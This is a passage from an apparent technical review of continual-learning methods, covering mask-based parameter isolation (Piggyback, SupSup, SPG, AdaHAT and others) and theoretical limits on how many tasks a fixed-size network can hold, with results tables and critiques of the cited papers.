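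$$r_{ji} \leftarrow r_{ji} - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j}\,w_{ji}\,x_i$$

Here $E$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose that a higher output $y_j$ would reduce the error, so that $\partial E/\partial y_j$ is −1, and that a weight of −0.5 receives the input 2. The product of these three values is +1, so $r_{ji}$ falls. With a step size of 0.0001, it drops below the threshold after about 50 steps. The weight then switches off and stops lowering the output. After training, Piggyback discards the $r_{ji}$ values and stores only the mask.

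Mallya and colleagues added five tasks to VGG-16 and compared the result with PackNet, which they trained on the tasks in two opposite orders. The table gives the percentage of test images each method got wrong.

| Task | Piggyback | Separate networks | PackNet, birds first | PackNet, sketches first | New output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 20.99 | 21.30 | 22.30 | 29.69 | 36.49 |
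| Cars | 11.87 | 12.49 | 15.81 | 21.66 | 54.66 |
| Flowers | 7.19 | 7.35 | 10.33 | 10.25 | 20.01 |
| Paintings | 29.91 | 29.84 | 32.80 | 31.48 | 49.53 |
| Sketches | 22.70 | 23.54 | 28.62 | 24.88 | 58.53 |
| Total size (MB) | 621 | 3,222 | 587 | 587 | – |

Piggyback matched the accuracy of separate networks while using less than a fifth of their storage, and the order of the tasks made no difference because each mask is independent of the others. It also worked on a large task, classifying the 365 kinds of scene that PackNet had learned, with an error of 46.71% compared with 46.35% for a separate network.

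The method did somewhat less well in deeper networks. On ResNet-50, its error on paintings was 28.67%, over 4 points higher than a separate network's. Giving the task its own batch normalisation parameters reduced the error to 25.92%.

However, Piggyback works well only when the frozen weights provide useful features for the new task. When Mallya and colleagues replaced the ImageNet weights in ResNet-50 with weights trained only on scenes, the error on birds rose from 18.41% to 28.50%. With random weights, it was 66.24%. Because the weights stay frozen, Piggyback cannot learn features that the original network lacks, and what it learns for one added task cannot help with another.

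### SupSup: masks over random weights

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless started from random weights. Its method, SupSup, randomly sets every weight in a layer to either $+c$ or $-c$ and never trains it. The seed of the random number generator is enough to regenerate these weights, so SupSup needs to store only the seed and the masks. When the task is known, SupSup finds its masks much as WSN does, by training a score for every weight.

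The main test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, divided into 100 tasks of ten classes each. BatchE, an earlier method, trains the shared weights on the first task and then learns a small set of scaling factors for each later task.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Storage (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 92.55 | 10,222.8 |
| SupSup, largest masks | 89.58 | 195.2 |
| SupSup, medium masks | 88.68 | 101.0 |
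| SupSup, smallest masks | 86.37 | 65.5 |
| BatchE | 81.50 | 125.0 |

SupSup's smallest masks for all 100 tasks together took less space than one trained ResNet-50 (about 102 MB). SupSup's tasks were easier than Piggyback's, which may explain why it worked with random weights when Piggyback did poorly. Each SupSup task had ten classes, while Piggyback's bird task had 200 and far fewer images per class. SupSup also keeps separate normalisation statistics for each task.

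Using random weights lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. In *Exclusive Supermask Subnetwork Training for Continual Learning*, Yadav and Bansal (2022) trained ResNet-18 to distinguish all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at once. Ordinary training reached 63.9% accuracy, and SupSup was at least 8.3 points lower whatever share of the weights it switched on.

A new mask can still benefit from old ones. Wortsman and colleagues started each task's scores from the average of all earlier masks. On 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, this raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.66%, the same as trained networks that used 36 times as much storage.

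### Finding the right mask from the output

If the task is unknown at test time, SupSup looks for the mask that gives the most confident prediction, meaning the one with the lowest entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$. Entropy is low when one class gets most of the probability. With two classes, it is 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 0.9.

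To avoid running every mask separately, SupSup blends all $k$ masks into one, with an equal weight $\alpha_i = 1/k$ for each:

$$p(\alpha) = f\Big(x,\; W \odot \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i M^i\Big)$$

It then computes how the entropy would change if each $\alpha_i$ rose slightly, and picks the mask whose $\alpha_i$ would reduce the entropy fastest. One gradient calculation is enough to rank all the masks. For tasks that are hard to tell apart, a slower version drops the worse half of the masks and repeats the calculation until one is left, which takes about 12 rounds for 2,500 tasks.

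Wortsman and colleagues tested this on 2,500 tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in its own fixed way. SupSup inferred the task from a single image and averaged 93.45% accuracy, compared with 94.71% for separately trained networks.

This success depended on adding unused outputs. Each task has ten digits, but the network for the 2,500 tasks had 500 outputs. Training makes each mask keep the unused outputs low for images from its own task. A wrong mask was not trained on the image's task, so it gives some probability to the unused outputs, which raises its entropy. In a larger network with 250 tasks, accuracy was 95.66% with 200 outputs but only 57.03% with 25.

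Shuffled-digit tasks are also unusually easy to identify, since they are equally difficult and look completely different from one another. With digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, SupSup needed the slower search and a batch of 128 images to infer the task. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when a wrong mask gives overconfident predictions, which limits its use on harder and less uniform tasks.

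### Training whatever is still free

ExSSNeT, the method that Yadav and Bansal introduce, combines SupSup with ordinary parameter isolation. It learns a mask for the new task while all weights stay fixed, and then trains only the selected weights that no earlier mask has included:

$$M_t^{\text{free}} = M_t \wedge \neg\,(M_1 \vee M_2 \vee \dots \vee M_{t-1})$$

WSN protects old weights in the same way but trains its weights and scores together. ExSSNeT learns the mask first, so a task with no free weights can still use its mask. Yadav and Bansal say that the method then reduces to SupSup, but by then the weights have been trained on earlier tasks. As in Piggyback, the new mask therefore selects from useful features instead of random weights.

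| Task sequence | SupSup (%) | All selected weights trained (%) | ExSSNeT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 62.1 | 23.9 | 67.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 5 tasks | 50.6 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 100 tasks | 90.34 | 89.02 | 91.21 |

The middle column shows why ExSSNeT does not retrain old weights. When Yadav and Bansal trained every selected weight, old or new, forgetting reached 54.4 points on CIFAR-100. In the 100-task sequence, an average of 90% of each mask's weights already belonged to earlier tasks, and ExSSNeT's advantage over SupSup shrank to less than a point. Each of those tasks had only two classes, so there was also little room for improvement.

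Yadav and Bansal also tried starting each new mask from the most useful old one. They chose the old mask by testing features from each past task with a nearest-neighbour classifier, as Veniat and colleagues did for whole modules. This raised SupSup's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62.1% to 67.1% without training any weights, almost the same gain as from ExSSNeT's weight training. Combining this with weight training gave 70.5%.

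None of these experiments repeats the test that PackNet failed, in which a network filled with 40 similar tasks had to learn to recognize house numbers. A mask would allow the network to leave out weights that don't suit the new task, which PackNet can't do, but it could not add features that the network lacks.

### How many bits a mask needs

Mask-only methods never run out of trainable weights, but every task adds to their storage. If a mask switches on a share $p$ of $n$ weights, the number of bits needed to identify it among all masks of that size is

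$$\log_2\binom{n}{pn} \approx n\,\big[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

For a million weights and $p$ = 5%, the expression in brackets is 0.286, so each mask takes about 286,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. The last column shows how many masks take as much space as the million weights at 32 bits each.

| Share of weights switched on | Bits per mask | Masks that equal the network in size |
|---|---|---|
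| 1% | 81,000 | 396 |
| 5% | 286,000 | 112 |
| 10% | 469,000 | 68 |
| 25% | 811,000 | 39 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 32 |

The formula is symmetric, so a mask that keeps 95% of the weights takes as much storage as one that keeps 5%. Piggyback's flower mask switched off only 4.5% of VGG-16's weights and would compress to about a quarter of its original size. SupSup's masks take more storage than the minimum because SupSup stores the position of each active weight as a 16-bit number. A mask that keeps 5% of a million weights then takes 800,000 bits.

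Storage can fall below these figures if the masks resemble one another. Kang and colleagues reported 0.22 bits per weight for WSN, less than the formula gives even for WSN's sparsest masks, so their compression must have used some regularity, such as overlap between tasks. Overlap reduces the storage each new mask needs, but the total still rises with every task.

Wortsman and colleagues tried to avoid this growth with a Hopfield network, a matrix of fixed size that can store many patterns and recover one from an approximation of it. The matrix has an entry for every pair of mask positions, so they kept it small by masking units instead of weights. On five tasks with two digits each, the recovered masks gave 97.43% accuracy.

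But masks over units already take little memory. Their network had two hidden layers of 2,048 units, so an ordinary mask takes 512 bytes. Even with a separate matrix for each layer, the matrices have over 8 million entries and take about 34 MB, the same as about 65,000 ordinary masks.

### Graceful forgetting

Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019), in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, argue that a network should give up a small, controlled amount of accuracy on each task if this leaves room for later ones. They call this graceful forgetting. Because the frozen weights never change, each task loses accuracy only once, when the method prunes the network after training on that task.

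The method works on whole neurons. It trains a task with a penalty that favours small weights, then measures each neuron's average output over the training data. Neurons above a threshold $\theta$ are active and the rest are free. This divides the weights into three groups:

- Weights between active neurons stay frozen.
- Weights from free neurons into active ones become zero, as under the strict one-way rule that Mallya and Lazebnik used for whole filters.
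- Weights into free neurons get new random values and train on the next task.

PackNet removes a preset share of the weights, whatever the resulting accuracy. Golkar and colleagues instead set a limit on how much accuracy can be lost, a margin of $m$ percentage points. They train models with several settings, keep those within $m$ points of the best validation accuracy, and prune each one as far as the margin allows. They then choose the model with the fewest active neurons.

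With ten tasks of shuffled digits and a margin of 0.05 points, average accuracy was 98.42%, compared with 98.48% for separate training and 97.0% for EWC. After these tasks, the two hidden layers were 18% and 40% full. The network could learn about 25 tasks in total at the same accuracy before its last hidden layer ran out of free neurons.

A harder sequence started with CIFAR-10 and continued with five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. With a margin of 1 point, the network had no free weights left after the fourth task, and accuracy on the remaining two tasks dropped sharply. With a margin of 2 points, it had free weights until the last task. A stricter margin for early tasks therefore did more harm to later ones. Retraining the surviving weights after pruning, as PackNet does, allowed a margin of 4 points with almost no loss on the first task.

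Golkar and colleagues compared their method with penalties such as EWC but not with HAT or WSN. Graceful forgetting delays saturation but does not prevent it. Once the last hidden layer is full, a new task can train only its own output layer, or nothing if all tasks share one output layer.

### SPG: slowing down important weights

The method in *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning*, called SPG, lets old weights move during later training. It gives each weight an importance $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and reduces its gradient accordingly:

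$$g' = (1-\gamma)\,g, \qquad \gamma = \left|\tanh\!\left(\frac{g_{\text{end}} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)\right|$$

Here $g_{\text{end}}$ is the weight's gradient at the end of a task, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all such gradients in the layer. A weight whose gradient equals the mean has an importance of 0 and stays fully trainable. A weight whose gradient is one standard deviation from the mean trains at 24% of the normal rate, and one that is three standard deviations away trains at 0.5%.

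After each task, SPG keeps each weight's highest importance so far. It also estimates how much each weight affects the outputs for earlier tasks, using the new task's images because the old ones are no longer available. SPG slows learning in the new task's output layer too, according to the average importance of weights in the rest of the network. Otherwise, training would mostly adjust the output layer and change the shared features little.

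SPG uses no masks when the network runs, so every task uses all the weights. It stores one importance value per weight, however many tasks there are. Unlike freezing, it doesn't guarantee that the network's outputs on old tasks will stay the same. A lower rate slows a weight's movement but doesn't limit how far it can go, and SPG has no penalty like EWC's to pull it back.

The next table shows the effects on new and old tasks separately. "New tasks" compares accuracy on a task just after it is learned with the accuracy of a separate network, and "old tasks" shows how much accuracy on the task changes afterward. The longer sequence covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ten at a time.

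| Sequence | Method | Final accuracy (%) | New tasks (points) | Old tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | HAT | 71.8 | −4.6 | 0 |
| | WSN | 76.9 | +0.5 | 0 |
| | SupSup | 75.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| | SPG | 75.9 | +5.0 | −5.9 |
| ImageNet, 100 tasks | HAT | 45.3 | −3.8 | 0 |
| | WSN | 51.9 | +2.9 | 0 |
| | SupSup | 48.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| | SPG | 58.1 | +10.2 | −1.2 |

On 20 tasks, SPG's forgetting cancelled its gains and WSN finished slightly ahead. On 100 tasks, SPG learned new tasks much better and forgot little. The longer sequence didn't inherently cause much less forgetting, since plain sequential training lost 17.9 points on it and 20.5 on the shorter one. SPG may have forgotten less because a weight's importance can only rise, so more and more weights change slowly as tasks accumulate.

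SupSup learned new tasks almost as well as separate networks did, even over 100 tasks. Learning only masks therefore avoided the decline in performance that comes when free weights run out. But SupSup gained nothing from earlier tasks, so it missed most of the possible transfer.

Both SPG's partial protection of weights and its way of measuring their importance contributed to its accuracy on the 100 tasks. Using the importance values to either freeze each weight or leave it fully free lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 51.1%. Using them in a penalty like EWC's lowered it to 52.7%. Keeping partial protection but measuring importance with the Fisher information, as EWC does, lowered it to 48.8%.

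When tasks were similar, such as recognising different people's handwriting, SPG's accuracy on old tasks rose by an average of 1.8 points during later training, an improvement that strict freezing rules out.

After the 100 ImageNet tasks, SPG had completely blocked 6.3% of the weights, compared with 99.9% for HAT. These figures understate how much SPG restricts training, because a weight with an importance of 0.99 counts as unblocked even though it hardly changes during training.

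### AdaHAT: small changes to units that HAT would freeze

HAT blocks a weight completely once earlier tasks have used the units at both ends. AdaHAT, by Wang and colleagues, keeps HAT's masks but replaces the block with a small rate:

$$g' = \frac{r}{n+r}\,g, \qquad r = \frac{\alpha}{R+\epsilon}$$

AdaHAT counts how many earlier tasks have used each of the two units the weight connects, and $n$ is the smaller count. $R$ is HAT's measure of how many previously unused units the current task uses. The constants are $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. If $n$ is 0, the rate is 1 and the weight trains normally.

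If only one earlier task has used the weight, the rate is about $10^{-6}$ when the new task takes all the unused units ($R = 1$) and rises to $10^{-5}$ when it takes none ($R = 0$), as happens in a full network. Both rates are ten times lower for a weight that ten tasks have used. AdaHAT therefore behaves like HAT while unused units remain, and afterwards makes the largest changes to the weights used by the fewest earlier tasks.

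Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 20 tasks of shuffled digits.

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | New tasks (points) | Old tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 67.64 | −30.54 | −0.11 |
| AdaHAT | 79.90 | −2.49 | −14.68 |
| HAT's masks with no weights blocked | 48.83 | −3.14 | −49.68 |
| EWC | 52.25 | −8.86 | −42.04 |

AdaHAT lost almost 15 points on old tasks and gained 28 on new ones. In a sequence of 50 tasks, HAT was slightly ahead until about the eighth task, when it ran out of free weights and its average began to fall steeply. AdaHAT stayed ahead from then on.

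HAT fills up unusually early in these tests. The network was small, with hidden layers of 256, 100 and 64 units, and Wang and colleagues set HAT's penalty for using new units to 0.1 instead of the usual 0.75 because they wanted to study a full network. A higher penalty would probably have delayed the decline.

The comparison on shuffled digits is more informative than their test on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, where HAT itself lost 45.59 points on old tasks. A working block should prevent such a loss. The network was ResNet-18, so shifting batch normalisation statistics are a likely cause.

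Surprisingly, a rate of $10^{-5}$ can cause 15 points of forgetting, possibly because of the optimiser. Wang and colleagues used Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking a weight's gradients by a constant factor hardly changes its steps. The factor matters only because Adam adds a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$, to the divisor.

A gradient of 0.001 multiplied by $10^{-5}$ is also $10^{-8}$, which makes the step half its normal size rather than a hundred-thousandth of it. This fits the finding that raising $\alpha$ to $10^{-5}$ caused much more forgetting. With plain gradient descent, the same settings would probably leave old weights almost frozen, so anyone who changes the optimiser would have to choose $\alpha$ again.

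### Why lowering $s_{\max}$ failed

De Lange and colleagues tried to free capacity in HAT by lowering $s_{\max}$, the setting that makes its gates sharp. Small reductions did almost nothing, and large ones caused catastrophic forgetting. The shape of the gate explains both results. The table shows the rate at which a weight can train if both units it connects have an embedding value of 0.05.

| $s_{\max}$ | Gate value | Training rate of the weight |
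|---|---|---|
| 400 | almost exactly 1 | 0.0000002% |
| 200 | 0.99995 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 25 | 0.78 | 22% |

Halving $s_{\max}$ leaves the weight practically frozen, while dividing $s_{\max}$ by 16 lets the weight train at more than a fifth of the normal rate. The change also applies to all units at once, regardless of how many old tasks depend on them. If old tasks then run with $s_{\max}$ divided by 16, a unit that should be fully on passes only 78% of its output, which alters the answers on those tasks even before any weight has changed.

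AdaHAT avoids these problems because it sets the training rate directly, without changing the gates. The rate depends on how many tasks use a weight, and it stays very low until the network is nearly full. AdaHAT reduces forgetting to a tolerable level but does not eliminate it, and a tenfold increase in $\alpha$ causes a large drop in performance. It also has not been shown to work on the image sequences where De Lange and colleagues saw HAT collapse.

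### SPARS: freezing the most important weights

After each task, SPARS (October 2026) estimates every weight's importance, either from the Fisher information or from how strongly the weight affects the score of the most likely class. The latter needs no labels. SPARS then treats the weights in three ways:

- It freezes the most important ones, usually 200,000 per task when task labels are available.
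- It penalises changes to their neighbours, the weights up to one position away in the same small filter.
- It leaves the rest free to train on new tasks.

The training error for a new task then becomes

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{neighbours}} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$. This is EWC's penalty, limited to the neighbours. (The published algorithm adds the squared difference to the gradient itself, which would push every weight in the same direction. This is probably a slip in notation.)

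On ten TinyImageNet tasks with known labels, SPARS scored 61.61% and WSN 49.36%. The comparison is weak, because Aldaajani and colleagues took the WSN score from another paper and did not include HAT. They also list SPG at 21.14%, whereas its own paper reports 48.4% on ten TinyImageNet tasks with a different network. Their measure averages accuracy over every stage of the sequence, which tends to favour methods that forget, because most forgetting happens after the early stages.

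In the experiments, small training steps may have protected old tasks more than the division into three groups did. The shared network trained with a step size of $10^{-5}$, against 0.9 for the output layer. The penalty's gradient was only about 0.001% of the gradient from the new task, so the penalty barely constrained the neighbours. In class-incremental tests, freezing 700,000 weights instead of 100,000 for each task after the first changed average accuracy by only 0.09 points and reduced forgetting from 15.86 to 14.77.

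Aldaajani and colleagues do not report forgetting for the tests with known labels, so it is unclear how much of SPARS's score in those tests comes from retaining old tasks and how much from learning new ones. Their longest sequence had ten tasks, and at most 27% of the network was frozen or penalised in the class-incremental tests, so SPARS has not yet been tested on a full network.

### Protecting pathways instead of weights

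*Learning without Isolation* (2025) argues that old knowledge depends more on the pathways through a network (the routes of active channels from input to output) than on the exact values of the weights. It argues against protecting parameters because the number that must be protected grows with the number of tasks.

One method merges the network for the old tasks with one trained on the new task. Channels in the two networks may have similar functions but different positions, so the method uses graph matching to choose which channels to pair. A typical task activates only some of the channels, which leaves other pathways available for new knowledge.

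Merging changes the weights that old tasks use, so it loses the exact guarantee that freezing provides. How well old tasks are protected depends on how well the matching keeps their pathways intact. If many tasks need different pathways, they will eventually have to share channels, and a fixed network can still run short of capacity.

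## Theoretical limits on the number of tasks

A network of fixed size cannot hold an unlimited number of unrelated tasks, however it chooses its modules or masks, because its parameters can store only so much information. If each of $d$ parameters lies between 0 and 1, and the smallest usable difference between two values is $\delta$, the network stores at most

$$C = d\,\log_2(1/\delta)\ \text{bits}$$

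*Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) derives a limit on the number of tasks from the network's capacity of $C$ bits. If the tasks are independent and each needs at least $R$ bits, the network can hold no more than $C/R$ of them. For example, a network of 1,200 parameters, at 32 bits each, stores at most 38,400 bits, so it can hold at most 38 tasks that need 1,000 bits each, whatever the training method.

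Real networks fill up long before they reach this limit. De Lange and colleagues' PackNet could store 112 million bits but was saturated after 11 tasks, although the training labels for each task contain only about 4,600 bits. A network must store more than the training labels to recognise new images, but the gap is so large that the pruning rule, rather than a lack of storage, must have caused the saturation.

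Cheng also derives an "impossibility triangle", in which a network cannot combine zero forgetting, a fixed size and training without access to old data. The proof only holds for more than $C/R$ tasks, so PackNet can have all three on a short sequence. Cheng attributes EWC's accuracy of 18.9% on five digit tasks to exhausted capacity, but the same network reached 85.9% with replay, so exhausted capacity can't be the explanation.

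### Tasks that share features

A network of fixed size can hold the fewest tasks when the tasks are independent. *Continual learning* (Peng and Risteski, 2022) studies tasks that all depend on the same few features of the input. With 1,000 inputs and 100 tasks, separate linear models need 100,000 weights. If ten shared features are enough, the features take 10,000 weights and the tasks' output layers another 1,000. Each further task then adds ten weights instead of 1,000.

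One algorithm freezes each old task's output layer and changes the shared features only in directions that leave its answers on old tasks almost unchanged. For linear features, it provably learns every task without forgetting earlier ones.

The algorithm in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations* (Cao, Liu and Vempala, 2021) first tries to solve each new task with existing features, and learns new ones only if the error is too high. If $k$ linear features underlie all the tasks, a version that periodically condenses its features needs at most $2k$, however many tasks arrive. Veniat and colleagues' module search is based on a similar idea but has no such guarantee.

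Learning nonlinear features is much harder. Peng and Risteski construct a case in which one set of features would suit every task, yet no algorithm can guarantee even a 50% chance of keeping the error below 1/1,000 on all of them. This is because the learner must fix each output layer before it sees the later tasks, and an early choice can be incompatible with what those tasks need. The proof assumes a fixed number of features from a known family, so it doesn't rule out methods that add modules.

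For some simple models, memory need not grow with the number of tasks. *PMF-CL* (2026) needs memory proportional to $d^2$ for regression problems, where $d$ is the number of weights. In linear regression, the total squared error on all past tasks is a quadratic function of the weights, and about $d^2$ coefficients describe it exactly. Minimizing this function gives the single set of weights with the lowest total error, but that error may still be high if the tasks conflict. A network with a million weights would need about a trillion coefficients.

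### Memory that grows with every task

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proves that shared structure does not always help. In its setting, a learner can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task but can carry only a limited number of bits to the next one. This limit covers everything it keeps, including weights, masks and stored examples. After the last task, the learner must, with at least 99% probability, produce one yes-or-no function whose error is at most $\epsilon$ on every task.

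They show that for some families of functions, a sequence of $k+1$ tasks requires memory of at least the order of

$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\epsilon}\ \text{bits}$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits that describe one input, and $d$ is now the VC dimension of the family instead of the number of parameters. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

This is surprising because a single function in the family solves all the tasks and can be written down in only about $db$ bits. The learner needs about $k$ times as many because there is no way to tell, during the early tasks, which of their details will matter later.

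The proof divides the learner's work among three people. In its simpler version:

- Alice has the first $k$ tasks. Each has $d$ groups of $kd$ possible inputs, and in every group one secret input has the label 1.
- Bob has the last task, which returns to the groups of one of Alice's tasks. In each group it gives the label 0 to half of the inputs, never including Alice's secret one.
- Charlie receives one input from one of those groups. It is either Alice's secret input or one of Bob's, and Charlie must name its label.

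Alice passes the learner's memory to Bob, who updates it and passes it to Charlie. There are $kd$ groups, and Alice doesn't know which one Charlie will be asked about. If her message is much shorter than $kd$ bits, it contains almost no information about that group. Bob then has to describe his own half of the group, which also takes about $kd$ bits. So at least one of the two messages must be about $kd$ bits or longer. The full proof replaces the secret inputs with secret lines of points, which adds the factor $b$.

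Charlie makes Bob's knowledge count as memory. Without Charlie, Bob could use his own data as a lookup table without it counting as memory, and use Alice's function for everything else.

### When tasks come back

The memory requirement falls sharply if the learner can go through the whole sequence several times. With $c$ passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs about $(k/\epsilon)^{2/c}\,db$ bits, apart from smaller factors. For $k = 100$ tasks and an error of $\epsilon = 1\%$, the factor $(k/\epsilon)^{2/c}$ is 100 with four passes, 10 with eight and about 3 with sixteen.

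The algorithm uses boosting. On each pass it trains a simple classifier, giving more weight to examples that the earlier classifiers got wrong, and at the end it combines all the classifiers by vote. The combined classifier usually lies outside the original family of functions. The algorithm needs this freedom because a learner that must output a function from the family can reduce its memory by a factor of at most about $c^3$.

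Chen and colleagues see this as encouraging for replay. But stored examples count as memory, so a learner that replays them is still subject to the one-pass bound. It needs less memory only if it can return to the old tasks themselves, as when a robot keeps revisiting the same places.

### Masks, growing networks and known tasks

The bound is on total memory, not the number of weights. A progressive network adds the bits it needs for new tasks as new columns, and SupSup adds them as masks. A fixed network can use spare bits in its existing weights until they run out.

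The proof supports a weaker conclusion when the network is given each input's task label. In the example above, all of Alice's inputs have the label 1 and all of Bob's have the label 0, so a network with the task label could answer correctly without storing any input. In task-incremental learning, the bit-counting limit still applies, but this construction does not show that memory must grow with every task. The construction is more relevant to class-incremental learning.

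Chen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that worst-case bounds are often a poor guide to practical difficulty, especially in machine learning. The proof uses randomly chosen hidden information, unlike natural images, which share edges, textures and shapes.

*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) bounds forgetting in networks trained by gradient descent, in terms of the network's width, the number of examples and the number of tasks. It assumes much simpler data, with artificial tasks whose average inputs point in perpendicular directions.

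### Dividing a fixed budget between frozen and trainable parameters

He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, ask how much of a model to freeze when its total size is fixed. Their model is linear:

$$y = x^{\top}u + z^{\top}q + \text{noise}$$

The inputs $x$ and $z$ are random numbers from a normal distribution. Training on the first task updates both groups of parameters, $u$ and $q$. Training on the second task keeps $u$ frozen and changes the $p_2$ parameters in $q$ as little as possible while fitting that task's $n$ examples exactly. This differs from parameter isolation because both tasks use the same $q$, and training on the second overwrites it.

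Forgetting here means how much further the parameters end up from the values that are correct for the first task. If the first task has no noise, He and colleagues' expression simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{forgetting}] = \frac{n\,\eta}{p_2-n-1} - \frac{n\,\xi}{p_2}$$

$$\xi = r\|q_1\|^2 - \|q_2-q_1\|^2, \qquad \eta = r\|u_2\|^2 + (1-r)\Delta^2 + \sigma^2$$

The subscripts mark the correct values for each task. $\Delta$ is the distance between the correct values of $u$ for the two tasks, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the second task, and $r$ is 1 minus the ratio of the number of examples in the first task to the total number of parameters.

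The first term is the harm done when $q$ has to compensate for errors in the frozen part. It becomes very large when $q$ has only slightly more parameters than there are examples. The second term is what the model learns about the first task from the second, which helps only if the two tasks need similar values of $q$.

The best split exists only if $\xi > \eta > 0$, and is then

$$p_2 = \frac{(n+1)\,(\xi+\sqrt{\xi\eta})}{\xi-\eta}$$

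With $n = 99$, $\xi = 4$ and $\eta = 1$, the optimum is 200 trainable parameters, so a model with 1,000 parameters would freeze 800 of them. Forgetting is then −0.99, which means the first task improves. Forgetting would be +1.65 with 120 trainable parameters and −0.35 with 800.

Substituting the optimum into the formula gives $-\frac{n}{n+1}(\sqrt{\xi}-\sqrt{\eta})^2$, which is always below zero, so the negative value is not specific to this example. The rule therefore covers only tasks similar enough for the second to help the first. If $\eta$ is larger than $\xi$, forgetting is positive at every split and falls as $p_2$ grows, so under the formula it is lowest when as little as possible is frozen. The derivation also holds the sizes of $u$ and $q$ constant while $p_2$ changes, though moving parameters from one group to the other would normally change both.

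In a deep network, the trainable layers receive features that depend on the frozen ones, and distance between parameters predicts accuracy poorly. He and colleagues used a ResNet to test a different prediction of the theory, that freezing helps more when tasks are similar. When CIFAR-100 tasks shared classes, forgetting was 20.84 points with most of the network frozen and 22.45 with all of it trainable. On corrupted bird photographs, forgetting was slightly higher with freezing, at 23.96 points against 23.21. These results fit the theory, but the differences are small, and no experiment varied the split between frozen and trainable parameters to look for the predicted optimum.

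### How much information it takes to select a subnetwork

An isolation method must also choose the right parameters for each task. Cheng defines context channel capacity, $C_{\text{ctx}}$, as the largest amount of information that the parameters in use can carry about a context signal, such as a task label. An ordinary network uses the same weights for every input, so its capacity is zero. A network with a different mask for each of $K$ tasks has a capacity of $\log_2 K$ bits. Cheng claims that

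$$\text{forgetting} \ge \Big(1-\frac{C_{\text{ctx}}}{\log_2 K}\Big)\times\text{maximum forgetting}$$

whenever the capacity is below $\log_2 K$. Five tasks would need 2.3 bits and a million tasks only 20, so selecting a subnetwork takes very little information compared with storing one.

However, the proof does not establish the inequality. One step drops a −1 from the lower bound, which makes the bound too strong. With five tasks and no context, the original expression gives 66% of maximum forgetting rather than 100%. The proof also assumes that parameters which don't reveal the task must fail on it, but one set of weights can solve several tasks, as (3, −1) did in the two-weight network.

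Cheng's own experiments also contradict the claim. Plain training, replay and a method called CFlow all had a measured capacity of zero, so if the claim were true, forgetting would have been as high as possible with all three. On five tasks involving digits, forgetting was 97.1 points with plain training, 12.5 with replay and 6.1 with CFlow.

Only hypernetworks, which generate another network's weights from the context, showed no forgetting. However, Cheng trained them on all five tasks together, so the result is weak evidence about learning in sequence. Cheng suggests that the context channel could in principle distinguish about $2^{59.5}$ tasks. But the hypernetwork's own weights are finite, and the bit-counting limit applies to them as it does to any other network's.

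The most useful part of the work is a test of whether a network uses its context. Given the wrong task label, the hypernetwork's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 1.2%. CFlow's accuracy stayed at 92.4% with the wrong context, so it must not have been using it. Inferring the context was harder on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 77.7% with the task label but 54.4% when the network inferred the context from the average and spread of the pixels. A gradient-based signal restored accuracy to 77.0% but required labelled images at test time.

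### How many experts a sequence needs

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, analyse a mixture of experts, a network with several modules, called experts, and a router that selects one or more of them for each input. In their model, every expert is a linear regression, and one of $N$ tasks arrives at random in each round. The router sends the whole task to one of $M$ experts, and only that expert trains.

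If the number of experts $M$ is at least of the order of $N\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of tasks, every task gets its own expert. The experts first explore for about $M/\eta$ rounds, where $\eta$ is the router's step size. After that, their weights stop changing, so they forget nothing more. Extra experts only prolong the exploration. With a step size of 0.5, it lasts about 20 rounds for ten experts and 40 for twenty.

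A network can also have fewer experts than tasks. If the tasks fall into $K$ groups of similar tasks, about $K\ln K$ experts are enough, and each specialises in one group. Some forgetting remains because the tasks within a group differ slightly. As with shared features, the number of modules needed then depends on the number of groups rather than the number of tasks.

The router must stop training at some point. One part of its training loss favors sending similar tasks to the same expert, and another favors using all the experts equally. At first, the router's scores for experts that handle different tasks move apart. Li and colleagues prove that with further training the scores move closer together again, and the router starts to send tasks to the wrong experts. Their algorithm therefore freezes the router after the exploration phase, once the scores meet a convergence test.

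The tests used ResNet-18 experts on six image classes, with each class treated as a type of task that recurred over 300 or 350 rounds.

| Experts | Router | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | Tiny ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 17.1 | 17.4 |
| 8 | Frozen after exploration | 25.5 | 37.6 |
| 8 | Trained throughout | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 | Frozen after exploration | 32.9 | 28.3 |
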